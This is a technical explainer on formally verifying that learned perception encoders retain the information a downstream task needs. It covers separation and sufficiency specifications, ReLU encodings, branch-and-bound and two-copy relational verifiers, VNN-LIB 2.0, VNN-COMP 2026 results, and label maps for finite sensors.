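# Formally verifying that learned perception networks keep the information a task needs

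## What it means for a perception network to keep the information a task needs

A perception network is a trained neural network that turns raw sensor data, such as the pixels of a camera image, into a much shorter list of numbers. A later component, such as a controller that steers a vehicle or a classifier that names an object, receives only that list. Engineers usually judge a perception network by running it on recorded examples and counting mistakes. Formal verification is harder because it requires a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody recorded. One property worth proving is that the short list contains all the information the later task needs.

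Suppose a car must brake for an obstacle 10 metres away but drive on when the obstacle is 60 metres away. If the perception network produces the same numbers in both situations, a controller that receives only those numbers can't act correctly in both, however well it is trained.

Mathematically, a neural network is a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that takes one input $x$, computes $2x+1$, and replaces a negative result with 0. The network therefore computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$, so the input 1 produces 3 and the input −1 produces 0. The function $\max(0,a)$ is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network that combines ReLUs with weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and the network computes one linear formula within each.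 Even the one-input example loses information, because every $x$ at or below −1/2 produces 0 and later computations cannot distinguish −1 from −100.

The perception network, or encoder, $E$ maps a sensor reading $x$ to its representation $E(x)$. The task variable $t(x)$ is the quantity the later task depends on, such as the distance to an obstacle. Two inputs form a collision if the task must treat them differently but they have the same representation. A fiber is the set of all inputs that share one representation. In the toy network, the fiber of the output 0 is the half-line $x \le -1/2$.

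### Where the information can go missing

A wrong decision alone is not enough to identify the source of the error. The sensor may never have captured the relevant fact because the obstacle was out of range. The encoder may have discarded the fact, or the representation may contain it but the later component does not use it. A proof about $E$ addresses only information lost in the encoder.

That loss can occur before any learned layer. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied the image-resizing step in several vision-language models, which answer text questions about pictures. They constructed pairs of images that have different correct answers but are bit-for-bit identical after resizing, and proved that no later processing can beat chance on such a pair. They did not measure how often natural errors arise this way. A proof that starts at the first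 learned layer would not cover this loss, so $E$ has to include the preprocessing.

A model that keeps information but doesn't use it can look the same from outside as one that has lost it, but a better encoder would be the wrong repair. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, asked vision-language models to match unfamiliar squiggles between two images, choosing from four options. The small model Qwen3VL-2B answered 29.0% correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the shapes at the best-performing layer, the closest match was right 74.2% of the time. For the 8B version, the figures were 57.1% and 86.1%. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports a similar gap for text inside images, which models can recognise and still fail to use.

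Information theory puts a ceiling on all of this. Let $T$ be the true value of the task variable in the world, $X$ the sensor reading, $Z = E(X)$ the representation and $A$ the action that follows. Mutual information, $I(T;Z) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$, is the average reduction in uncertainty about $T$ from knowing $Z$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, the data-processing inequality gives

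$$I(T;A) \;\le\; I(T;Z) \;\le\; I(T;X).$$

Processing therefore cannot add information about the world. The right-hand inequality becomes an equality exactly when $T$ and $X$ are independent given $Z$, meaning that the raw image provides no further information about $T$ once the representation is known. The condition on the stages fails if the controller has a second sensor or a memory of earlier frames, because these give it another source of information about $T$. The inequality then applies to everything the controller receives, taken together.

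The sensor's loss is $H(T) - I(T;X)$ and the encoder's loss is $I(T;X) - I(T;Z)$. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) make a similar split in *Observations Meet Actions* for robots that must infer a hidden condition, such as an unknown load, from their own recent movements. Their "processing gap" is the information lost by cutting the history to a short window, and their "encoder gap" is the information lost in compressing that window. The remaining drop, $I(T;Z) - I(T;A)$, is not necessarily a failure, because a choice between braking and driving on carries at most one bit about distance, and the task may require no more than that.

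### Four specifications

**Injectivity** is the demand that different inputs never receive the same representation. For all $x, x'$ in the input set,

$$E(x) = E(x') \;\Rightarrow\; x = x'.$$

It mentions no task, which is convenient, but it asks for far too much. An encoder is supposed to merge two photographs of the same obstacle that differ in a speck of sensor noise. Compression also rules it out on a full space of images: a continuous function cannot map an open region of $n$-dimensional space into fewer dimensions without merging points. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove the corresponding result for a stronger two-sided condition called bi-Lipschitz, in which distances between representations stay within fixed factors of distances between inputs. Several methods for estimating a network's uncertainty had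 relied on that condition while using layers that shrink the image. (Where injectivity is possible, checking it can still be expensive: *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the question is coNP-complete for even a single ReLU layer.)

The **separation property** brings in the task. For chosen thresholds $\delta, \varepsilon > 0$ and all $x, x'$ in the input set,

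$$|t(x) - t(x')| \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|E(x) - E(x')\| \ge \varepsilon.$$

Separation requires that inputs whose task variables differ by at least $\delta$ have representations at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The margin $\varepsilon$ is needed because a later component with rounding error or noise cannot use a difference in the fifteenth decimal place. The most similar requirement in the literature is the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition, which *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses to keep distinct examples from collapsing together. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) likewise requires that semantically distinct inputs not share an embedding. Separation measures distance in the task variable instead of the input, so the representation may discard changes in lighting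 as long as it preserves changes in distance to the obstacle.

Albarghouthi writes properties as a condition on the inputs, one or more runs of a network, and a condition on the outputs. Separation can be written this way as a two-copy query, which runs the same $E$ on two inputs. A counterexample is a concrete pair of inputs.

**Decision sufficiency** compares outcomes. Let $S$ be the full state, $\ell(a,S)$ the loss from taking action $a$ in that state, and $\rho$ a decision rule. The representation is decision-sufficient when

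$$\min_{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\rho(Z), S)\big] \;=\; \min_{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\rho(S), S)\big],$$

so that the best rule reading only the representation does as well as the best rule reading everything. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, call the difference between the two sides the information gap. They separate it from two further costs: restricting the controller to a limited family of rules, and fitting the chosen rule badly. What counts as the full state matters too. If $S$ is the physical scene, the gap includes whatever the sensor missed; if $S$ is the sensor reading, the gap belongs to the encoder alone.

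The answer also depends on the loss. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, considers two inputs for which the probability of a positive label is 0.55 and 0.95. If all that counts is naming the likelier label, the encoder may merge them, because "positive" is the best answer for both. If the task is to report the probability, it may not. For finitely many states, each with positive probability, the gap is zero exactly when every fiber has one action that is best for all its members. This is not a condition on pairs. Li and Shen give three states in which every two share a best action and the three together share none, so a check that only ever compares two inputs can pass a representation that is not sufficient. (With finitely many readings, exact tests exist.)

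The last candidate is a **mutual-information threshold**, $I(T;Z) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen number of bits. If $T$ is continuous and the encoder retains it exactly, $I(T;Z)$ is infinite, so in practice the threshold applies to a rounded or noisy version of $T$. Estimating $I(T;Z)$ from images is a separate problem.

Injectivity and separation are worst-case properties, so a single bad pair refutes them, however rarely it occurs. Mutual information is an average over a distribution of inputs, and so is decision sufficiency as defined here, although one can bound the excess loss state by state instead. Averages can hide the rare cases that safety engineers worry about. For example, if an obstacle appears in one frame in a thousand, its presence or absence has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so an encoder that erases every obstacle loses only that much information. Li and Shen similarly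 show that, for decisions, a rare state can rule out a uniform guarantee while adding almost nothing to the average loss.

### Two neurons, worked by hand

Let the inputs be pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and let

$$E(x) = \big(\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),\; \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)\big).$$

The encoder $E$ loses information even though its input and output are both two-dimensional. It maps both (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) to (0, 0.3), so it is not injective. Each fiber is a diagonal line segment along which $x_1 - x_2$ is constant.

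If the task variable is $x_1$, that pair is a collision, with values 0.2 and 0.5. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) also both give (0, 0), although their $x_1$ values differ by 1, the full width of its range. Separation for $x_1$ therefore fails for every $\delta$ up to 1 and every positive $\varepsilon$.

For the task variable $x_1 - x_2$ the result reverses. Write $d$ and $d'$ for the two values of the difference. If both are positive, only the first neuron is active and the representations differ by $|d - d'|$ in that coordinate; if both are negative, the same holds for the second. If $d > 0 > d'$, the first coordinate changes by $d$ and the second by $|d'|$, and these add up to $d - d'$. Hence for every pair of inputs (zero values fit either case)

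$$|E_1(x) - E_1(x')| + |E_2(x) - E_2(x')| = |(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1' - x_2')|.$$

Separation holds with $\varepsilon = \delta$ for every $\delta$ if distance is the sum of absolute differences. With ordinary straight-line distance, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = \delta/\sqrt{2}$, so the specification has to include the distance measure as well. Both neurons are necessary, because without the second the network would output 0 on the entire triangle where $x_2 \ge x_1$.

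The two averaged specifications need a distribution, so suppose all points of the square are equally likely. A controller that must decide whether $x_1 > x_2$ can do so without error by checking whether the first output is positive. If it must instead decide whether $x_1 > 1/2$, its best rule is to answer yes only when $x_1 > x_2$. That rule fails on two triangles of area 1/8 each, one where $x_2 < x_1 < 1/2$ and one where $x_2 > x_1 > 1/2$. Its error rate is 1/4, while a rule that reads $x$ itself makes no errors, so the information gap is 1/4. The mutual information between the representation and the correct answer is about 0.36 bits out of a possible 1. A threshold of 0.3 bits would therefore accept this encoder, even though a controller using it must be wrong at least a quarter of the time on this task.

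### Which specification implies which

Injectivity is the strongest condition, provided the full state means the sensor reading. A decision rule could in principle invert $E$ to recover $x$ and then act on it, so injectivity implies decision sufficiency for every loss, and $I(T;Z)$ equals its maximum, $I(T;X)$. If the input set is closed and bounded and $E$ and $t$ are continuous, injectivity also implies separation for some positive $\varepsilon$, but that $\varepsilon$ may be too small to be useful. For example, the encoder $E(x) = x/1{,}000{,}000$ is injective on the interval from 0 to 1, but it maps that interval to one only a millionth of a unit long.

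Separation gives approximate decision sufficiency. The task variable varies by less than $\delta$ within a fiber, so a controller can pick one state in the fiber and take the best action for it. If the loss depends on the state only through $t$, and changes by at most $L$ per unit of $t$, the extra loss in any state is at most $2L\delta$. Separation does not guarantee exact sufficiency. With a braking threshold at 20 metres and $\delta$ equal to 1 metre, it allows obstacles at 19.8 and 20.3 metres to share a representation, even though only one of them requires braking. Decision sufficiency does not imply separation either, because a decision-sufficient encoder may merge 30 metres with 60 if the right action is to drive on in both cases.

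A mutual-information threshold below the maximum has no fixed place in this order. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a state that takes the values 0, 1 or 2 and two alternative signals about it. A correct response to 1 or 2 earns one point, and no response to 0 earns anything. The paper's probabilities imply that the first signal carries about 0.31 bits about the state and the second 0.66, but the best expected score is 1/2 with the first signal and 3/8 with the second. Most of the second signal's extra information is about the value 0, where the response doesn't affect the score. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar problem in training. A representation can achieve the highest possible mutual information between successive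 states and still merge two states that need different actions. In the paper's small example, the resulting policy earned half the optimal return.

Mutual information determines whether a representation keeps what a task needs only when it reaches its maximum, $I(T;Z) = I(T;X)$. The representation is then as good as the sensor reading for every loss that depends on the world through $T$ alone. Gu and colleagues argue for a converse, that a representation satisfying a strong form of sufficiency for control must fully retain the hidden condition. Their proof requires different conditions to have different optimal values, so it fails when two conditions differ only by swapping two equally good destinations.

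### Why test accuracy is not a proof

Suppose $x_1$ is the task variable for the two neurons above, and $x_2$ equals 0.5 in every recorded example. The formula $0.5 + E_1(x) - E_2(x)$ recovers $x_1$ perfectly on those examples, so no test drawn from them will show an error. But at the input (0.2, 0.8), the formula returns −0.1 instead of 0.2.

More data of the right kind would expose that failure, but it would not fix a second weakness of accuracy, which is that it measures the encoder and the later component together. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that networks whose encoders retain quite different information can make the same predictions, so predictions alone cannot establish a property on which those encoders differ. In a small demonstration in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two networks both classify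 a toy dataset with about 99% accuracy, but one of them gives strongly correlated features to the two classes. Training a separate decoder, or probe, to read the task variable out of the representation is a more direct test, but Sevetlidis treats probes as diagnostics only. A probe may fail simply because it is too weak, and even a successful one has only been shown to work on a sample.

A proof needs a stated set of inputs and a stated task. The set matters because the two-neuron encoder is injective on the line $x_2 = 0.5$ but not on the square. The task matters because, on the square, the same encoder keeps all the information needed to compute $x_1 - x_2$ but not enough to recover $x_1$ at the corners. Albarghouthi, among others, argues that specification is harder than verification. With a road camera, for example, requiring the property to hold for every combination of pixel values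 is far too strong, because most combinations are meaningless noise. But nobody can write a formula for the set of images the camera could really produce.

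## How a verifier checks that two inputs stay distinguishable

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, and tries either to prove the property or to find an input that breaks it. Most verifiers work by searching for the violation. A pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the stated set violates separation if

$$t(x) - t(x') \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|E(x) - E(x')\| < \varepsilon.$$

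Only one order needs checking, because swapping $x$ and $x'$ covers the case where $t(x')$ is larger. If the verifier establishes that no such pair exists, it has proved separation. If it finds one, the pair is a collision or, when the two representations differ by less than $\varepsilon$, a near-collision. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's standard labels, SAT if the search has a solution and UNSAT if it has none, so UNSAT is the result that proves separation.

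*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) uses "2-safety" for properties that relate two runs of one program, as this two-copy query does. The generic way to check them is self-composition, which treats the network and a copy of itself as one larger network with input $(x, x')$ and output $(E(x), E(x'))$.

The verifier also needs $t$ in a form it can compute with. For the two-neuron network, $t$ can be $x_1 - x_2$. For a camera, if $t$ is the distance to an obstacle, nobody can write it as a formula over pixels. The query usually has to start instead from a description of the scene that includes the distance, and a model that turns the description into an image.

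### Robustness is the opposite demand

Albarghouthi describes robustness as the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. To check the usual, local form, the verifier takes one recorded image $x_0$ and searches for a slightly altered image that the network classifies differently, aiming to show that none exists. The output for $x_0$ is a known constant, so the query needs only one copy of the network.

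A robustness proof provides no evidence that an encoder keeps the information a task needs. An encoder that maps every input to 0 passes every robustness test at every radius, but it fails separation if the input set contains two inputs whose task variables differ by $\delta$.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines global robustness, a two-copy version of robustness, as the requirement that a chosen output differs by at most a given amount for all pairs of inputs within a given distance of each other. This looks much like separation with the inequalities reversed. The reversal matters for the tools because a global robustness proof needs an upper bound on a difference, while a separation proof needs a lower bound.

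### Encoding, bounding and splitting

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, which solvers handle well. The difficulty is the ReLU. Let $a$ be the number entering a ReLU and $y = \max(0,a)$ the number leaving it, and suppose the verifier already knows that $a$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. A **mixed-integer encoding** adds a switch $z$ that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

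$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge a, \qquad y \le u z, \qquad y \le a - l(1-z).$$

With $z = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le a$, so $y \ge a$ forces $y = a$. With $z = 0$, the third inequality forces $y = 0$, and $y \ge a$ then gives $a \le 0$. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU is already linear and needs no switch. A general-purpose optimiser can then search over all the switches and real-valued variables together.

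With exact arithmetic, this method is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved. It is also complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Both guarantees assume that $t$ and the distance measure are piecewise linear. The sum of absolute differences and the largest coordinate difference meet this condition, but straight-line distance does not. However, verification is NP-complete even in simple cases, as Elboher and colleagues note, and the worst-case running time of current solvers grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

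**Bound propagation** gives up exactness for speed. The simplest kind pushes intervals through the network: if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie in $[0,1]$, then $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and its ReLU in $[0,1]$. Better versions keep linear formulas instead of plain intervals, and enclose each ReLU in a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge a, \qquad y \le \frac{u(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

These inequalities remain when the switch $z$ may take fractional values. The triangle contains every true input-output pair of the ReLU, plus others that the network can never produce. Bound propagation is therefore sound but incomplete. The property holds if the bounds rule out a violation, but it may also hold when they don't.

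**Branch and bound** tightens bounds that are too loose for a proof. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input $a$ could still have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, $a \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier then bounds each case again, discards those it can prove, and splits the rest. This method is sound, and for ReLU networks it is also complete if an exact linear solver handles the final cases, because every ReLU is linear after finitely many splits.

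### The two-neuron network again

The earlier hand calculation showed that $E(x) = (\max(0, x_1-x_2), \max(0, x_2-x_1))$ separates the task variable $x_1 - x_2$. A verifier has to prove this mechanically. In this example, $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and distance is the sum of absolute differences. The two inputs have task values $d = x_1 - x_2$ and $d' = x_1' - x_2'$, and we assume $d \ge d' + 0.2$.

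Computing intervals for each copy separately does not prove that the two inputs stay distinguishable. The intervals only place every output of both copies between 0 and 1, which does not rule out identical representations.

The triangle bounds also fail. They allow both copies to output $(0.1, 0.1)$ for the pair $x = (0.55, 0.45)$ and $x' = (0.45, 0.55)$, where $d = 0.1$ and $d' = -0.1$. Running the real network on the pair gives $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, which are 0.2 apart, so they are not closer than $\varepsilon$. The counterexample is spurious because it comes from the loose bounds, and the verifier has to split.

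Two copies of two ReLUs have 16 sign patterns on paper. But the two ReLUs in a copy receive opposite numbers, so the sign of $d$ settles both of them, and the sign of $d'$ settles the other two (zero fits either sign). The combination of negative $d$ and positive $d'$ is impossible because $d$ is the larger. Three cases remain:

| Case | $E(x)$ | $E(x')$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d \ge 0$, $d' \ge 0$ | $(d, 0)$ | $(d', 0)$ | $d - d'$ |
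| $d \ge 0$, $d' \le 0$ | $(d, 0)$ | $(0, -d')$ | $d - d'$ |
| $d \le 0$, $d' \le 0$ | $(0, -d)$ | $(0, -d')$ | $d - d'$ |

The distance is at least 0.2 in every case, so the answer is UNSAT and separation holds, but with no slack. With $\varepsilon = 0.21$, the same search would return the pair above as a genuine near-collision.

### Why the second copy is expensive

If each copy of the network has $k$ undecided ReLUs, there are up to $2^k$ sign patterns to consider for one copy and up to $2^{2k}$ for two. With 20 undecided ReLUs per copy, that is about a million patterns for one copy and about a trillion for two. Branch and bound usually avoids most of them, but the worst case explains why doubling a network can do much more than double the running time.

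The size of the input region also affects how hard a query is to verify. In a local robustness query the input stays close to one image, so most ReLUs keep the same sign and need no splitting. Fukuda and colleagues tested this on a pair of copies with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, about 17 ReLUs were undecided when one input in eight could vary, and about 406 when all inputs could vary. Their verifier solved 41 of 45 problems in the first setting and 24 in the second. A separation query is harder in this respect than either, because $x$ and $x'$ must range over the whole input set and the condition on $t$ keeps them apart instead of close together.

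Bounding the copies separately also gives a needlessly loose bound on their difference. *ReluDiff* (2020), which compares two similar networks on the same input, reports that leading single-network verifiers struggled to show that two identical networks are the same. If a verifier only bounds each output to $[0,1]$, it can only bound their difference to $[-1,1]$, even though the true difference is 0. ReluDiff instead tracks the difference between corresponding neurons, layer by layer.

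The same idea works for one network on two inputs. Let $\Delta a$ be the difference between the numbers entering a ReLU in the two copies, and $\Delta y$ the difference between the numbers leaving it. Constant terms in the weighted sums cancel, and for the ReLU itself

$$\Delta a \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le \Delta y \le \Delta a,$$

with the mirror image for negative $\Delta a$. In the two-neuron network, if $d$ and $d'$ are within 0.05 of each other, this shows immediately that each output changes by at most 0.05. Separate intervals would allow a change of 1.

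Difference tracking helps less with separation, which needs a lower bound on $\Delta y$, because that inequality is mainly useful for its upper bound. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, but it can erase one, because both copies output 0 when both receive negative numbers. Knowing that $\Delta a$ is at least 0.2 therefore gives no positive lower bound on $\Delta y$. Difference tracking becomes useful for separation only after some splitting, since $\Delta y = \Delta a$ once both copies of a ReLU are active.

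### Published two-input verifiers

Early relational methods made little use of the link between runs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) describes one 2023 method that treated the runs as unrelated problems and another that linked them only at the input layer. A later method, RaVeN, carries bounds on the differences through every layer. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, extends RaVeN with branch and bound, splitting on the sign of the difference between two copies of a neuron instead of the sign of the neuron itself.

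The tests covered 817 global robustness problems. Some involved ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The others involved networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Network | Neurons | Problems | Time limit (minutes) | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
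| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30–120 | 10 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30–120 | 9 | 33 |

Together the two methods solved 319 problems, or 39%. On ACAS Xu, RaVeN averaged about 3 seconds and SABRE about 86, and on the convolutional MNIST network SABRE averaged more than six minutes. These networks are small by the standards of modern vision. For the image networks, "global" covered only pairs of inputs in a small box around one seed image, with no pixel more than 12/256 of the brightness range away from it, which is far from all the pairs of images a camera could produce.

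Splitting on differences usually helped. On ACAS Xu, it solved 67 problems that RaVeN alone could not, compared with 12 and 9 for two versions that split on individual neurons. On CIFAR-10, those two versions did better overall (28 and 31, compared with 23), mainly on problems where the two inputs had to be very close.

SABRE is sound but not complete, because knowing the sign of a difference does not make either ReLU linear. A separation verifier that split only on differences would have nothing left to split in the two-neuron query, where the differences entering the neurons already have known signs (at least 0.2 for the first, at most −0.2 for the second). The spurious pair from before would still satisfy all its bounds. Splitting on the signs of the individual ReLU inputs finishes the proof in three cases.

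### Proving separation with one copy

Sometimes the second copy is avoidable. Suppose someone supplies a function $g$ that estimates the task variable from the representation, and a verifier proves that $|g(E(x)) - t(x)| \le \eta$ for every $x$ in the input set. That is a one-copy query. Suppose also that $g$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between representations. Then for any pair with $t(x) - t(x') \ge \delta$,

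$$\delta \;\le\; g(E(x)) - g(E(x')) + 2\eta \;\le\; K\,\|E(x) - E(x')\| + 2\eta,$$

so the representations are at least $(\delta - 2\eta)/K$ apart. For the two-neuron network, $g(z) = z_1 - z_2$ recovers $x_1 - x_2$ exactly, with $\eta = 0$ and $K = 1$, and the verifier needs two sign cases instead of three.

This turns a probe from a diagnostic into part of a proof. However, refuting a particular $g$ doesn't show that the encoder has lost information, because another $g$ might still succeed. A SAT answer to a two-copy query does show a loss, because it comes with a specific pair of inputs that the encoder fails to distinguish.

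### Writing the query down: VNN-LIB 2.0

Until 2026, the standard language for verifier queries, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not directly express a query about two copies of a network, because it assumed one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users got round this by merging the copies into one large network file before verification. The merged file did not identify the two halves as the same network, so the verifier could not reuse bounds from one half in the other. It was also a different file from the one deployed.

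Version 2.0 allows several network declarations in one query, and an "equal-to" line states that two of them refer to the same file. The core of the two-neuron query looks like this, leaving out the version line and the limits on the inputs:

```
(declare-network E
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Z real [2]))
(declare-network E_copy
  (equal-to E)
  (declare-input Xc real [2])
  (declare-output Zc real [2]))

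(assert (>= (- (- X[0] X[1]) (- Xc[0] Xc[1])) 0.2))
(assert (< (+ (- Z[0] Zc[0]) (- Z[1] Zc[1])) 0.2))
(assert (< (+ (- Z[0] Zc[0]) (- Zc[1] Z[1])) 0.2))
(assert (< (+ (- Zc[0] Z[0]) (- Z[1] Zc[1])) 0.2))
(assert (< (+ (- Zc[0] Z[0]) (- Zc[1] Z[1])) 0.2))
```

The first assertion requires the task variables to differ by at least 0.2. The other four, one for each combination of signs, together require the sum of absolute differences between the representations to be below 0.2. With more than a few outputs, bounding each coordinate difference separately is better, because the number of sign combinations doubles with each added output.

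Two other additions let a query name a hidden layer and declare more than two copies. Naming a hidden layer allows $E$ to be the first part of a larger network without anyone having to cut it out. Checking decision sufficiency may require more than two copies, because comparing states two at a time is not always enough.

The word "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic. Many verifiers have always done this, but Roy and colleagues require the user to authorise it explicitly.

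### What verifiers could solve in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the annual verification competition, which gives the best overview of current tools. Thirteen tools competed. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, and each benchmark counted equally in the total.

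α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It combines fast linear bounds on a graphics processor with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer encoding only for smaller networks. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726) followed. The winner solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, and Vibecheck 92%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a standard attack and then bound propagation without any splitting, still solved 46%.

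These totals flatter the field a little, because almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark with tiny text classifiers. The winner's results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
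| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's parameter count poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only one pixel vary. On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it left 77 of 200 instances unresolved. For ACAS Xu, it typically needed less than three seconds per instance.

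None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a separation query. The most relevant is cGAN, in which a generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of distances supplied. This is a local form of the one-copy argument. If a verifier proves this property for two distance ranges whose permitted estimates don't overlap, an image generated from one range can't have the same representation as an image generated from the other at any layer whose output fully determines the estimate. In the 12 refuted instances, more than half of the total, the estimate left its permitted range.

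Every regular benchmark came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and four benchmarks in a smaller extended track existed only in that format. Two of those four appear to be relational, judging by their names, although the organisers had not yet published descriptions. On "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which presumably compares networks of the same shape with different weights, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 instances and refuted the other 4; PyRAT solved 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, 32. On "monotonic ACAS Xu", presumably two runs of one network, four tools refuted all 50. That benchmark therefore tested the search for counterexample pairs but not the ability to prove that none exist. (Another benchmark, NN4Sys, does mix some two-input monotonicity properties with simple error bounds, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its instances.)

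For the 2026 competition, the organisers also changed how they judge counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct if one tool proved the original property and another refuted a slightly relaxed one. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output also satisfies its constraints exactly, the counterexample is valid. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that answered UNSAT.

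The rule would matter for a tight separation property like the two-neuron one. A pair whose task variables differ by 0.19995 would not count, while a pair that satisfies the input condition but has representations 0.20005 apart would earn points without refuting anyone's proof.

An UNSAT answer, which claims that no collision exists, is harder to check than a reported collision, which anyone can confirm by running the encoder on both inputs. Verifiers also have bugs, and eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox may answer UNSAT when its samples suggest that no violation exists, and its author acknowledges that such answers are unsound. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which placed tenth overall, came first by reporting proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for the overall winner.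 No other tool produced a counterexample, so ACT's answers counted as correct. The benchmark's designers had already removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such proofs can be very large because they record every split. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property on a smaller, simplified network, then proving that this network covers every behaviour of the original. They present this as work in progress, without an evaluation. The competition's organisers aim to require proofs for UNSAT answers in the longer term.

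## Sensors and features with finitely many readings

If a sensor has finitely many readings, a program can go through them one by one without bounding any ReLUs. Robotics theorists have worked on this case for decades. A typical question is whether a robot with a working plan can still complete its task if its sensor is replaced with a cheaper one that cannot tell certain readings apart.

### Merging readings

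Saberifar, Ghasemlou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering*, describe such a change with a label map. For observations, this is a function $h$ that sends each original reading $y$ to a non-empty set $h(y)$ of new readings, any of which the robot may receive. If the sets for two readings overlap, the robot can no longer always tell those readings apart. In one of the paper's examples, rose-tinted lenses over a camera change each pixel $(r,g,b)$ to $(r,0,0)$, so scenes that differ only in green or blue look identical. An encoder $E$ is a label map that gives each input exactly one new reading, and it merges the inputs within each fiber.

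A label map is destructive if the merging ruins the task. The simplest case is a filter, a finite-state machine that issues an output, such as a motor command, after each observation. The map $h$ is non-destructive if the filter still gives the same outputs for every sequence of observations after $h$ changes its labels. For planning, a map is destructive on a set of plans that solve a problem if it breaks every plan and non-destructive if it breaks none, so a map that breaks only some of them is neither.

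To test a filter that always has a single correct output, a program first applies $h$ to the filter's labels. One reading may now lead to several states, so the program tracks the set of states the filter could be in and follows every possible reading from there. If it reaches a set containing states with different outputs, the map is destructive. The search always ends, although the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the filter.

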